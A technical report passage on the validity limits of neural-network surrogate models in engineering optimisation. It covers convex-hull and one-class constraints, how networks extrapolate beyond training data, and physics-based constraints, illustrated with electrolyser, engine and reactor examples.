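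In experiments by Thind and colleagues, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimiser returned. The conformal guarantee does not apply to returned decisions because they are not exchangeable with random calibration cases. Keeping the optimiser close to the data does not restore the guarantee. In the example, the unsafe point lies inside the square from which the calibration data came, so it would pass both a range limit and a hull test. Thind and colleagues instead calibrate the margin on a sample of returned decisions, each checked against the true constraint. Every margin they certified this way had a violation rate below its target on new problems.

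In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) optimised the layer thicknesses of power modules, the switching units in electric vehicles and renewable-energy converters, using surrogates trained on 48 simulated designs. With two of the search algorithms, 82% and 69% of the best designs had at least one thickness within 1% of a range limit, where the training data were thinnest. In new simulations of selected designs, the warping was within 1.1% of the prediction, but the surrogate had underestimated the stress in the ceramic layer by up to 26%.

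Yeh then added the newly simulated designs to the training data and repeated the search. After two rounds, the error at the designs with the lowest predicted stress had fallen from 26% to about 10%. Some of the remaining error may come from the simulation's mesh, because refining it changed the simulated stress by up to 16%. The initial surrogate was also weak, with an R² of about 0.3 on held-back designs, so its 26% error is not typical of a well-fitted model.

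*Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, the reservoir study mentioned in the first section, similarly found that the largest differences between surrogate-based and simulator-based results came mainly from well settings near or beyond the edge of the training data. In one case the surrogate also led the search to a different local optimum, which can happen even where its errors are small.

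### Hull constraints in optimisation

The membership test fits directly into an optimisation problem. The weights become extra variables, the three conditions become linear constraints, and the optimiser can then return only points in the hull.

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, restricted inputs to the region covered by training data when optimising a combustion engine. They trained a network on 64 drives of 25 minutes each, with one row of data per second. Its inputs were fuel injection, engine speed and compression ratio, and its outputs were nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide and torque. The optimiser had to minimise emissions over a drive while delivering a prescribed torque every second.

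With range limits alone, the optimizer chose a combination of fuel and engine speed for which there were no data, and the predicted emissions were negative. Hull constraints removed the fault, and the new solutions resembled the training drives. That resemblance is reassuring, but it does not measure how accurate the predicted emissions are. The error was easy to notice because emissions cannot be negative. An equally wrong prediction of low but positive emissions would have looked like a good design.

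Yang and colleagues note that the best engine may lie far from the training data, where the constraint prevents the optimiser from finding it. They suggest optimising the surrogate, running the original model at the solution, adding the result to the training data, and repeating. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) takes a similar approach and redraws the hull around the current samples in each round.

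Size is a practical obstacle, because one weight for each of the 96,000 rows of engine data at each of the drive's 1,500 time steps would add 144 million variables. With only three inputs, a developer can instead compute the faces of the hull once and use them as constraints, but the number of faces can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) start from a subset of the training points and add corners of the full hull until the best solution lies within the hull of the selected points.

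In control problems, the plant passes through many operating points on its way to a target, and the surrogate must be valid at each one. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) therefore applies its validity limit along the optimiser's current trajectory. Requiring validity under all conditions would reject good designs because of conditions that never arise, while checking only a few preselected conditions could miss operating points on the trajectory where the surrogate is invalid.

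#### A hydrogen system without a hull

In *Combining Simulation with Machine Learning and Optimization to Assess Green Hydrogen Production*, Starreveld, Frowijn and colleagues (2025) used decision-tree models and neural networks to plan offshore wind farms that make hydrogen in the Dutch North Sea. These models replaced a simulator that takes about a minute per run. The team kept every decision within the ranges they sampled, such as 34 to 134 turbines and 500 to 2,000 MW of electrolysers. They followed the general method of Maragno and colleagues but reported no hull constraint.

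Restricting inputs to the convex hull of the data would have changed little in their case, because besides 4,000 random runs they simulated all 96 combinations of extreme values, with three distances from shore. When the data include every corner of a box, the convex hull is the whole box. However, the random split probably put about a fifth of the corner runs in the validation and test sets, so the hull of the training points alone would be somewhat smaller.

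The optimiser's solutions were still at the edges of the allowed range. The first used the largest electrolyser allowed and the shortest distance to shore. When the planner required at least 100 km, the optimiser returned 200 km, although earlier screening runs had shown that cost tends to rise with distance. An error in the cost model may have caused this, since its predictions were off by 11% on average.

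Starreveld and colleagues protect against such errors by running each solution through the simulator again at three levels of electrolyser power consumption, which takes about three minutes. They describe a trust region, which keeps the optimiser near the data, as only a partial remedy if planners want to consider designs outside the sampled ranges.

### Where the hull goes wrong

The hull includes every gap between training points. All four electrolyser runs were at 50 or 80 °C, but the hull includes every temperature in between. At 65 °C and 1.0 A/cm², in the middle of the hull, the formula and S₁ both give 2.0% hydrogen, while S₂ gives 5.1%. Both surrogates match the training data and the query passes the hull test, yet S₂ is wrong by 3.1 percentage points. The hull test also accepts queries in empty space when the data have a hole, form separate clusters or follow a curved band.

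A single bad record can greatly enlarge the hull. If a faulty sensor adds a point at (80, 0.2), the hull grows from 50% to 72% of the box and includes the query at (78, 0.3). The same happens if the point is genuine but the only one in that corner, because the hull test does not account for how many runs are nearby. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may predict better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a sparsely sampled region inside it.

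The hull also depends on how the developer expresses the inputs. Changing units makes no difference, but a nonlinear change does. At 65 °C, the hull of the four runs allows 0.6 to 1.5 A/cm². A developer might give the network 1/i instead of i, because hydrogen content is roughly proportional to 1/i. The hull of the same four runs would then allow 0.33 to 1.33 A/cm² at that temperature, while range limits would stay the same.

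An ellipsoid is a common alternative that takes some account of how the data spread. It limits the Mahalanobis distance D from the mean μ of the training inputs:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together. In the electrolyser data, high temperature goes with high current, so a query with high temperature and low current is far from the mean. By this measure, (78, 0.3) is 1.8 times as far from the mean as the farthest training point. However, an ellipsoid is convex, so it also includes any gaps within the training data.

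In *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems*, Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a limit works. They optimised a simulated refinery unit under a series of emission caps, with a limit on Mahalanobis distance, then used a second network, trained on the surrogate's errors, to estimate the error at each solution. All eight solutions satisfied the limit, but the second network flagged all of them as weakly modelled. It estimated errors of 13 to 102 grams per second in the flow of fuel oil, compared with a typical test error of 10.

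These estimates depend on the accuracy of the second network, which detected 10 of 11 large errors in test data for the refinery but only 12 of 22 for a gas turbine. Ansar and colleagues have not yet confirmed the flagged solutions with new simulator runs. Even an error of 102 grams per second is only 0.2% of the fuel-oil flow, which may not matter to the refinery. The flag compares each estimated error with the surrogate's usual errors, not with a tolerance band.

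### Holes, clusters and one-class limits

Schweidtmann and colleagues propose using persistent homology to check the shape of the data before choosing a limit. The method draws a disc around every training point and grows all the discs together. As the discs overlap, separate groups of points merge, and rings of points can enclose holes that later fill in. Small gaps close almost at once, but a gap or hole that persists over a wide range of disc sizes is probably a real feature of the data. The method also works with more than two inputs, when the data can't be inspected on a plot.

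If the check finds no holes or clusters, they use the hull. Otherwise, they train a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns the outline of a data set from examples of valid points alone. It accepts a query x if

Σ αₖ · exp(−γ‖x − xₖ‖²) ≥ ρ

Each training point xₖ with a positive weight αₖ adds a bell-shaped bump centred on itself, and the classifier accepts inputs where the bumps sum to at least ρ. The accepted region can be non-convex, contain holes or consist of separate pieces. The parameter ν caps the share of training points that may fall outside the region, so the boundary need not expand to include a few outliers. The parameter γ controls the width of each bump, and Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it automatically is difficult.

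They compared the two limits on eight artificial data sets with two inputs. For each data set, they trained a network on a known function, used an optimiser to find the network's lowest prediction within each limit, and measured the error at that point.

| Shape of the data | Error with hull | Error with one-class limit | Hole or clusters found by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 | no |
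| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 | yes |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 | no |
| Box with hole | 1.65 | 0.70 | yes |
| Circle with hole | 0.41 | 0.02 | yes |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 | yes |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 | no |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 | no |

In the banana case, the optimiser's solution fell in the empty space inside the curve, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about +3. In the first box, noisy outliers had stretched the hull. The one-class limit gave a clearly smaller error in five cases and about the same in the other three.

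The table also shows a flaw in the proposed procedure. The check cannot detect a concave edge or an outlier, so a developer who followed the procedure would have used the hull for the banana and the first box, two of the three cases in which the hull did worst. Given these results, it would be safer to use the one-class limit whenever the optimiser can handle it. The extra computing time was small here. With a compact formulation, each problem took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds or less with the hull.

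The industrial test was more limited. It used about 10,000 records from a unit in Italy that recovers sulfur from refinery gases, with 20 inputs (five gas and air flows, each at four points in time). The check found holes and a separate cluster in the data, so the one-class limit was appropriate. The optimiser then took 0.33 seconds to find an air flow that brought the predicted gases almost exactly into the desired ratio. There was no physical model of the unit to test this result against, and the optimiser could change only one of the 20 inputs.

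### The dispute over high dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the hull loses its meaning when there are many inputs. They cite a theorem about N training points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls inside the hull if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

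and almost certainly outside if N is below it. With 100 inputs, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

The theorem is exact only in the limit, and real data can need many more points than the formula gives. For 20 inputs, it gives 51. Balestriero and colleagues tested image collections with 50,000 to a million training images, converting each image to 512 numbers and keeping only some of them. When they kept 10 numbers, 81 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 12 to 52% did, and with 30, at most 22% did.

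Correlated inputs help only if they are linearly related. If 100 inputs are all fixed linear combinations of four quantities, the data lie in a four-dimensional subspace, and the convex hull behaves as it would with four inputs. If the data instead follow a curve that bends through all 100 dimensions, the hull behaves as it would with 100 inputs, even though a single number describes the position along the curve.

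Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor predictor of failure, because image classifiers work well on test images that are nearly all outside it. Barbiero and colleagues had already found, across 109 classification data sets, that the number of input variables was only weakly associated with how well models handled new data.

In reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) examines a network's internal features, the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the output. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 features of the networks in this study to eight numbers, and sometimes four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the space defined by those few numbers, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

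When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images fell outside the hull of the training images, which allowed a comparison between hull membership and distance. Distance to the nearest training image better predicted whether the network classified an image correctly. The network was usually right about images just outside the hull but close to known examples, and was more likely to fail on images inside the hull but far from any example.

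The two papers disagree more about the meaning of "interpolation" than about the evidence. Both find that, when there are many input variables, whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the raw training inputs is a poor guide to accuracy. Both also rely on image classification, where the test and training images come from the same collection and an error is a wrong label. Neither shows that feature distance can bound the error of a surrogate that predicts a pressure or a hydrogen content, least of all when an optimiser chooses the inputs.

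### Five inputs or hundreds

With five inputs, the convex hull of the training data is a useful tool, but developers who generate their own data can often make it unnecessary. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, and random sampling is unlikely to reach them. The region within 10% of a given corner in every input makes up 0.001% of the box's volume, so 10,000 random runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. Adding one run at each corner makes the hull equal to the box, so range limits on each input are then enough to rule out extrapolation outside the hull. The surrogate still needs enough training runs in the interior to meet the tolerance band there.

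Range limits alone are unsafe if some corner runs fail, or if the data come from a real plant that never operates at certain combinations of inputs, because the hull then covers less than the box. The developer can add a hull test, or a one-class limit if the data have gaps or curved edges. Solutions from an optimiser still need a new run of the physics model, because the studies above found large errors inside these limits too.

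With hundreds of inputs, neither limit works well by itself. One of the power grids in the previous section has 199 loads. If they vary independently, a hull test on 100,000 training cases would reject almost every new case, including ordinary ones, and operators would soon switch the test off. Range limits would accept every ordinary case, but also the extreme combinations where the solver found the worst errors.

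Real loads tend to rise and fall together, so a few weighted sums of the loads may capture nearly all the variation in the data. If so, the developer can apply the hull test to those sums instead of to the individual loads. A second test then has to measure how far a new case departs from the usual pattern, because a large new factory in one district could leave the sums almost unchanged.

Distance can also be measured in the network's features, as run-time alarms often do. This can miss unfamiliar inputs, because a network learns to respond only to what varied in training. If every training run was at 30 bar, the network could not learn the effect of pressure from those runs, and a query at 10 bar may produce nearly the same features as a familiar one. A range limit on pressure would catch that query, so range limits are worth keeping even where they are far from sufficient.

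## What a network predicts outside its training data

Input limits can be too loose, and operators sometimes switch them off. The network then receives inputs unlike its training data and returns an output as quickly as usual, with no indication that it is an extrapolation. The output depends largely on the network's activation function.

### Straight lines and plateaus

Far enough from the origin, the output of a ReLU network along any ray is a straight-line function of distance. Inputs on a ray have the form t · v, where the direction v is fixed and the distance t grows. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b receives t(w · v) + b. Once t is large enough, the sign of this expression no longer changes, so the unit stays on or off. The first layer's outputs are then straight-line functions of t, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

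*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that feedforward ReLU networks of any depth become linear far enough outside the training range, and notes that the proof extends to smooth relatives of ReLU such as Swish. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that trained two-layer ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside that range.

In a tanh network, the first-layer units approach −1 or 1 instead. Later layers then receive nearly constant inputs, so the output levels off. According to *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), the distance from the final value shrinks at least as fast as C · e^(−κt). C and κ depend on the trained weights, so the theorem does not give where the plateau begins.

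### The electrolyser at low load

Suppose a developer trains a surrogate of the illustrative electrolyser on current densities from 0.5 to 2.0 A/cm², and the plant then drops to 0.1. At the lower edge of the data, the hydrogen content is 3.85% and its slope is

dy/di = −2 / (0.5 + 0.02)² = −7.40 percentage points per A/cm²

Extrapolating this slope down to 0.1 A/cm² gives 3.85 + 0.4 × 7.40 = 6.8%. The table compares this with other simple extrapolations, including one above the training range.

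| Continuation beyond the data | Hydrogen at 0.1 A/cm² (%) | Hydrogen at 3.0 A/cm² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the edge value | 3.85 | 0.99 |
| Straight line with the edge slope | 6.80 | 0.50 |
| Parabola with the edge slope and curvature | 9.08 | 0.74 |
| Physics model | 16.67 | 0.66 |

The parabola resembles the behaviour of polynomial networks, which multiply features together and, as *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) explains, extrapolate as polynomials.

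At 3.0 A/cm², every continuation is well below the 4% explosion limit, so the errors there hardly matter. At 0.1 A/cm², the straight line is almost 10 percentage points too low but still above the limit. It crosses the limit at 0.479 A/cm², almost exactly where the physics model does. The plateau stays below the limit, so the stream appears safe at any load.

An operator who kept the 0.9-point allowance from the margin calculation would have stopped at 0.63 A/cm², still within the range of the training data. That protection depends on where the data end. If the training data had started at 0.7 A/cm², the plateau would be at 2.8%, which is below even the stricter limit of 3.1%.

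These continuations are idealised, and trained networks vary. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on x² between −3 and 3, where the value at each edge is 9. A network with sigmoid units, which level off like tanh, reached plateaus near 20 and 23 because its units were still changing at the edge of the data and kept raising the output until they saturated. For the electrolyser, current can fall only 0.5 A/cm² below the training range before it reaches zero, so a tanh network might never approach its plateau.

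ReLU networks can also differ outside the training range because of terms that no test inside it can detect. Suppose a network contains the term c · ReLU(0.5 − i). This term is zero for every training case, so ordinary gradient training leaves c at its random starting value. At 0.1 A/cm², the term adds 0.4c to the prediction. If c = −7.5, the straight-line prediction of 6.8% falls to 3.8%, and the explosive mixture again appears safe.

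### Ways of leaving the data

In the low-load query, one variable is outside its training range. Queries can fall outside the training data in other ways, and range limits on the inputs catch only some of them.

| Change | Electrolyser example | Do range limits catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| One variable beyond its range | 0.1 A/cm² after training from 0.5 | Yes |
| An unseen combination | A hot stack at low load | No |
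| A new physical regime | Cooling fails and the water boils | Only if an input also leaves its range |
| A longer forecast | A day of predictions after training on one-hour runs | Not at the start |
| Ageing equipment | A thinned membrane | No |

Two cases later in the report also involve prediction outside the training data: a hydrogen-crossover test at 200 bar, and failures on unseen fusion devices and in long accident forecasts.

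### A flow reactor beyond its training ranges

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, by Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado, measures errors for several of these changes separately. The reactor is a channel 10 cm long and 1 mm high between two electrodes. A dissolved substance A flows through it and reacts at the anode. Its concentration C follows

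∂C/∂t = (v_m − v_x) · ∇C + D∇²C

Here v_x is the flow velocity, v_m accounts for the drift of charged particles in the electric field, and D is the diffusivity. The flow is fastest in the middle of the channel:

v_x = v₀ · (y/d) · (1 − y/d)

where y is the distance from the cathode and d the channel height. At the anode, the reaction consumes A at the rate j/F per unit area, with the current density

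j = j₀ · (C_s/C₀)^0.5 · exp(0.5Fη / (RT))

C_s is the concentration at the anode surface, C₀ is the concentration at the inlet, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. The overpotential η is the extra voltage that drives the reaction, and j₀ describes how active the electrode is. No A passes through the cathode, the inlet concentration stays at C₀, and the concentration gradient at the outlet is zero. The concentration is initially C₀ everywhere.

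The network has four hidden layers of 100 units and uses the SiLU activation function, the basic form of Swish. Its inputs are position, time and five operating variables: η, T, C₀, v₀ and D. Training penalised violations of the equations and of the boundary and initial conditions, and used no concentration data. The next section explains this method.

Fernández-García and colleagues then compared the network with a conventional finite-difference solver. For each set of operating variables, they calculated the root-sum-square of the differences in concentration over all grid points at five points in time, then divided it by the root-sum-square of the solver's concentrations. This error averaged 1.0% over 1,000 random cases inside the training ranges. The network was about five times as fast as the solver, so it takes roughly 1,150 simulations to save as much time as the 2.2 hours spent on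 training.

Each extrapolation test used inputs with one variable above its training range and the other four inside theirs. In the most extreme test, the variable exceeded its training maximum by up to twice the width of its range. The last column gives the average error as a multiple of the error inside the training ranges.

| Variable | Training range | Highest test value | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
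| Overpotential η (V) | 0–0.3 | 0.9 | 27.7 |
| Velocity scale v₀ (m/s) | 0–0.5 | 1.5 | 2.34 |
| Diffusivity D (10⁻⁹ m²/s) | 1–10 | 28 | 2.34 |
| Inlet concentration C₀ (mol/m³) | 100–1,500 | 4,300 | 1.31 |
| Temperature T (K) | 273–500 | 954 | 1.16 |

These tests used a coarser grid. If the error inside the training ranges was still about 1%, the average error outside them was about 28% for overpotential and 1.2% for temperature. Each average includes test values just above the training maximum, so errors at the highest values may be larger.

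The study attributes the result for overpotential to the exponential in the reaction rate. At 300 K, raising η from 0.3 to 0.9 V multiplies that exponential by about 110,000. There is probably a second cause. The reaction cannot consume A faster than A reaches the anode, so the true concentration levels off as the overpotential rises. The output of a SiLU network tends towards a straight line, and nothing in the network's structure makes it level off at the same point.

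The small errors for temperature are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they appear, because temperature enters these equations only through η/T, and raising T lowers that ratio to values that training already covered. Raising C₀ likewise makes the reaction weaker relative to the amount of A present. Lowering either variable would strengthen the reaction, but the tests covered only increases. A water-based electrolyte would have boiled away at 954 K, so the test at that temperature measures agreement with the equations, not with a real reactor.

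Two further tests stayed inside the training ranges. The average error was 1.23 times the usual value when one randomly chosen variable was within 10% of the end of its range, and 3.15 times when all five variables were near an end. The error was larger in these corners of the training region than when any single variable except overpotential was far outside its range. Random test cases rarely reach the corners, as the previous section explained.

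### A new physical regime

*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) tests models on one side of a phase transition after training them on the other. One example is a magnet. Above a critical temperature, its energy is lowest when it has no magnetisation. Below it, the energy has two minima, one for each direction of magnetisation. A feedforward network fitted the energies above the critical temperature almost perfectly but did not predict the two minima below it.

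In four of the five examples, the network's mean absolute error across the transition was 23 to 40% of the standard deviation of the true values. Three other methods, based on polynomials, waves or similarity to known points, had errors of at most 12% in those examples.

The fifth example, a fluid layer heated from below, shows that a low average error can be misleading. Strong heating makes the fluid circulate. Below a threshold, the fluid stays still and its temperature profile no longer depends on the heating strength. The network was trained on the circulating fluid. Outside that data, its tanh units levelled off, so its prediction barely depended on heating strength either. It had the lowest average error of the four methods, at 9.8%, but it misplaced the threshold by 10.8%, compared with 2.1 to 5.0% for the others. For a plant, the threshold may be the most important part of the prediction.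 An operator needs to know when cooling water will start to boil, and a low average error over the boiling regime does not guarantee an accurate prediction of that point.

### Longer forecasts

A surrogate that predicts one step ahead can forecast further by using each prediction as the input for the next. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the network multiplies an error in its input by at most L, then

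e_(n+1) ≤ L · e_n + ε

If a surrogate starts from an exact state, its error after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)), where ε is the largest error a single step can add and L is the largest factor by which a step can multiply the existing error. If a stack-temperature surrogate has ε = 0.01 °C and forecasts 300 steps, the error bound is 0.1 °C for L = 0.9, 3 °C for L = 1 and about 19 °C for L = 1.01. A one-step test would give the same result in all three cases.

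The accumulated error also changes the network's inputs. After enough steps, the network may receive a temperature that never occurred in training, even though the real plant is still in a state the training data covers. Checking range limits only at the start of the forecast would miss this, so software should check the inputs at every step.

Longer forecasts sometimes work. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) tested recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps, by feeding their own predictions back to them as input. The networks continued signals reasonably well beyond the training range, except when the recent past was a poor guide to what came next. They would likely do worse on an accident simulation in which a valve opens after hours of slow change.

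### Ageing equipment

A surrogate's prediction can become wrong as the plant ages, even if every input stays in its usual range. With the thinned membrane from the first section, a plant at 0.63 A/cm² has 6.0% hydrogen in its oxygen stream instead of the predicted 3.1%. No limit on current density can detect this error, and the physics model would give the same wrong answer.

The flow-reactor network has the same weakness because j₀ was fixed at 10 A/m² in training. If the electrode loses half its activity, the network still predicts the concentrations for a new electrode. In this model, however, halving j₀ has the same effect as lowering the overpotential by 36 mV at 300 K. An engineer who measured the loss could therefore correct the overpotential input without retraining the network, as long as the corrected value stayed within the training range. Both examples require measurements from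 the plant because the surrogate's usual inputs do not reflect ageing.

### Can networks extrapolate?

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data". It points out that the universal approximation theorem, by which networks can match any continuous function as closely as desired, applies only within a bounded region. That is correct, but this limit does not prove that every prediction outside the region is wrong.

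Data alone cannot determine what happens outside their range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) notes that infinitely many processes agree within any training range, to any chosen tolerance, and differ outside it. Two of its data sources, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π but by 11.9 at 2π. Something other than the data has to determine how the prediction continues, and extrapolation succeeds when that continuation suits the problem.

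Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extends both lines beyond that interval with almost no error. However, the training data must include every kink. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it cannot predict the others.

The choice of inputs can also make a network extrapolate correctly. If the electrolyser network receives 1/i instead of i, the hydrogen content is almost linear in the input. Extending the slope at the edge of the training data to 0.1 A/cm² then gives 18.6%, which is 2 percentage points too high, whereas the same extension with i as the input is 10 points too low. With 1/(i + 0.02) as the input, the relationship is exactly linear.

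*Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a mechanical drive. The model is a small set of linear equations, not a neural network. It extrapolated poorly when the drive was described by its inertia J, but the error stayed within 1% when 1/J was used instead. For a closed gas-turbine cycle, the method also kept errors below 1% at temperatures above the sampled range, where a recurrent network did worse. The method needed a measured controller signal as an extra input, so a forecast requires that signal in advance.

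#### How far smoothness helps

*Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that extrapolation can become more accurate with more data if the target function is smooth enough. The condition excludes kinks and jumps, and limits how close the test region can be to points where the function breaks down.

The electrolyser formula shows the principle for a polynomial fit with one input. It breaks down at i = −0.02, where the denominator is zero. If 0.5 to 2.0 A/cm² becomes the interval from −1 to 1, that point lies at −1.693 and the query at 0.1 A/cm² lies at −1.533. The theory converts a distance ω from the centre into

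ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

This gives 2.70 for the query and 3.06 for the breakdown point. Extrapolation can work because the first number is smaller. For a polynomial of degree n, the error bound at the query is proportional to n · (2.70/3.06)ⁿ, so for large n each extra degree reduces it by about 12%. But the bound on how much the fit magnifies errors in the data grows by a factor of about 2.7 per degree, so small solver errors would soon outweigh the gain.

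Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation is possible at a useful rate when a function of many inputs depends only weakly on most of them. They also trained ordinary tanh networks on standard test functions, including a six-input model of an electrical circuit. For the circuit model, they extended each input range by 30%, which put about 79% of the test points outside the training region. The error still fell as they added data, but more slowly. By their fitted rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in the training region and about 38 times as much in the extended region.

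The theorem does not apply directly to such networks, because it uses specially constructed ones whose design depends on the size of the test region. It also does not apply across a kink or jump in the surrogate's output, which a change of regime can produce.

Knowledge from outside the data can also limit extrapolation error. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) proves that projecting a prediction onto a region certain to contain the true function cannot increase its error. For example, if an engineer knows that hydrogen at 0.1 A/cm² must be at least 10%, raising a prediction of 6.8% to 10% brings it closer to the true value. The guarantee does not hold if the engineer is wrong about that minimum.

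### What a good test score shows

A network's score on held-out data measures how well it performs on similar cases. In *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, Giacomini and Huerta (2025) trained a network to predict the best shape of a structure from the position and angle of the force on it. They split the same 2,700 optimised shapes in several ways.

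| Cases held back | Relative mean squared error (%) |
|---|---|
| Random cases | 12 |
| Clusters surrounded by training cases | 13 |
| Three of the largest missing regions | 42, 44 and 60 |

The random score indicated the network's performance well in small gaps but poorly in large missing regions. Even in those regions, the network's predictions were useful as starting guesses for a conventional optimiser, which then needed about half as many steps. The final designs were within 4% of the reference in stiffness, the quantity being optimised.

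Turning an error inside the data into a bound outside them requires an assumption about the error's shape. Wei and colleagues calculate the largest possible ratio between the two for errors that belong to a chosen family of functions. For the electrolyser, suppose the surrogate's error is a polynomial of degree d in the current density. Its size at the query q = −1.533 is then at most A times its root-mean-square size over the training range, where

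A² = Σ (2n + 1) · P_n(q)², summed from n = 0 to d

and P_n are the Legendre polynomials, a standard family that starts with 1, x and (3x² − 1)/2. The last column assumes a root-mean-square error of 0.05 percentage points inside the range.

| Degree of the error | A | Largest error at 0.1 A/cm² (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 51 | 2.5 |

Surrogates with the same test score can therefore have very different errors at the query. Even the last row can underestimate a neural network's error. A surrogate could match the physics model perfectly down to 0.5 A/cm² and continue in a straight line below that. Its error would be zero inside the range and 9.9 points at 0.1 A/cm², which is impossible if the error is a polynomial. Wei and colleagues apply their bound only to models with fixed features. The bound held in all five of their examples, although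 the assumption was exactly true in only one.

Testing beyond the range gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving a few cases there, measuring how the error grows with distance, and using the trend to estimate errors further out, provided the system stays in the same physical regime. Even then, extending the trend is itself an extrapolation. The straight-line electrolyser surrogate is off by 0.18 points at 0.4 A/cm² and 0.92 points at 0.3 A/cm². At 0.1 A/cm², the error would reach 2.4 points if it kept growing by the same amount per step, or 25 points if it kept growing by the same factor. The actual error there is 9.9 points, which a single run of the physics model would reveal.

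## Building physical laws into the surrogate

Outside the range of its training data, a network's output needs another constraint, and a physical law is the obvious choice. Developers use such a law in three main ways. They penalise the network during training for breaking it, keep a physics formula and train the network to predict only the formula's error, or build the network so that its output cannot break the law.

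### A penalty for breaking the law

A physics-informed neural network has a training loss that includes a penalty for violating physical equations. For the stack temperature in the first section, the loss could be

Loss = mean (T̂ − T)² + w · mean (C · dT̂/dt − Q_gen + Q_loss + Q_cool)²

T̂ is the temperature predicted by the network, T is the reference temperature and w is the weight of the penalty. The second average runs over collocation points, which are times and operating conditions that the developer chooses freely. These points need no reference temperature because software can differentiate the network and insert the result into the energy balance. The method is therefore attractive when solver runs or measurements are scarce. The flow-reactor network in the previous section learned from such penalties alone.

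Training reduces the violations but does not remove them, and it penalises them only at the collocation points. Outside the region those points cover, the network is no more constrained than one trained without the physical law. Small violations can also accumulate into a large error. Suppose the network starts from the correct temperature and breaks the energy balance by at most 10 W. For a stack with a heat capacity of 50 kJ/K and heat loss that does not rise with temperature, the predicted temperature could be wrong by 0.72 K after an hour and by 17 K after a day. If the stack instead loses an extra 20 W for every kelvin it warms, the error cannot exceed 10/20 = 0.5 K.

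When a finished formula f(x) exists, the penalty can simply measure the distance from it:

Loss = (1 − α) · mean (ŷ − y)² + α · mean (ŷ − f(x))²

If both averages run over the same points, setting the derivative to zero gives the prediction that training aims for:

ŷ = (1 − α) · y + α · f(x)

With α = 0.3, the target is 70% measurement and 30% formula. The formula changes the targets only at the measured points, so the network learns nothing from it about conditions without measurements.

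### A formula plus a learned correction

A residual model adds a network r to a physics formula:

ŷ = f(x) + r(x)

The developer trains the correction r on the differences y − f(x). Outside the range of the training data, the formula f keeps its form, while the correction levels off or follows a straight line, depending on the activation function. A straight-line correction can eventually become much larger than the formula's output. Capping the correction at ±B keeps the prediction within B of the formula everywhere, but does not limit its distance from the plant's actual behavior.

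Another way to restrain the correction is to add λ · mean r(x)² to the loss. At each training point, the best correction is then

r(x) = (y − f(x)) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 2, the network is trained to correct only a third of the formula's error. A heavy penalty makes predictions steady by keeping them close to the formula, even where the formula is wrong.

### A law the network cannot break

In the illustrative electrolyser, a network could predict the leak L, in A/cm², and a fixed last step could turn it into the hydrogen fraction:

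y = 2L / (i + 2L)

This is the gas balance from the first section, with the network supplying the leak term. If the network's output passes through a function that is always positive, such as ln(1 + e^z), the hydrogen content lies between 0 and 100% and the gas balance holds for every input.

The effect on extrapolation can be large. In the earlier example, a network trained from 0.5 to 2.0 A/cm² is used when the plant drops to 0.1 A/cm². If the predicted leak stays at 0.01, the calculated hydrogen content is 16.7%, which is correct, whereas predicting the hydrogen content directly gave 3.85% when that prediction plateaued. Even a leak predicted 20% too low gives 13.8%. However, the network still has to learn the leak. If the leak really follows the second code described earlier, the true hydrogen content is 14.4% and the prediction is 2.3 percentage points too high.

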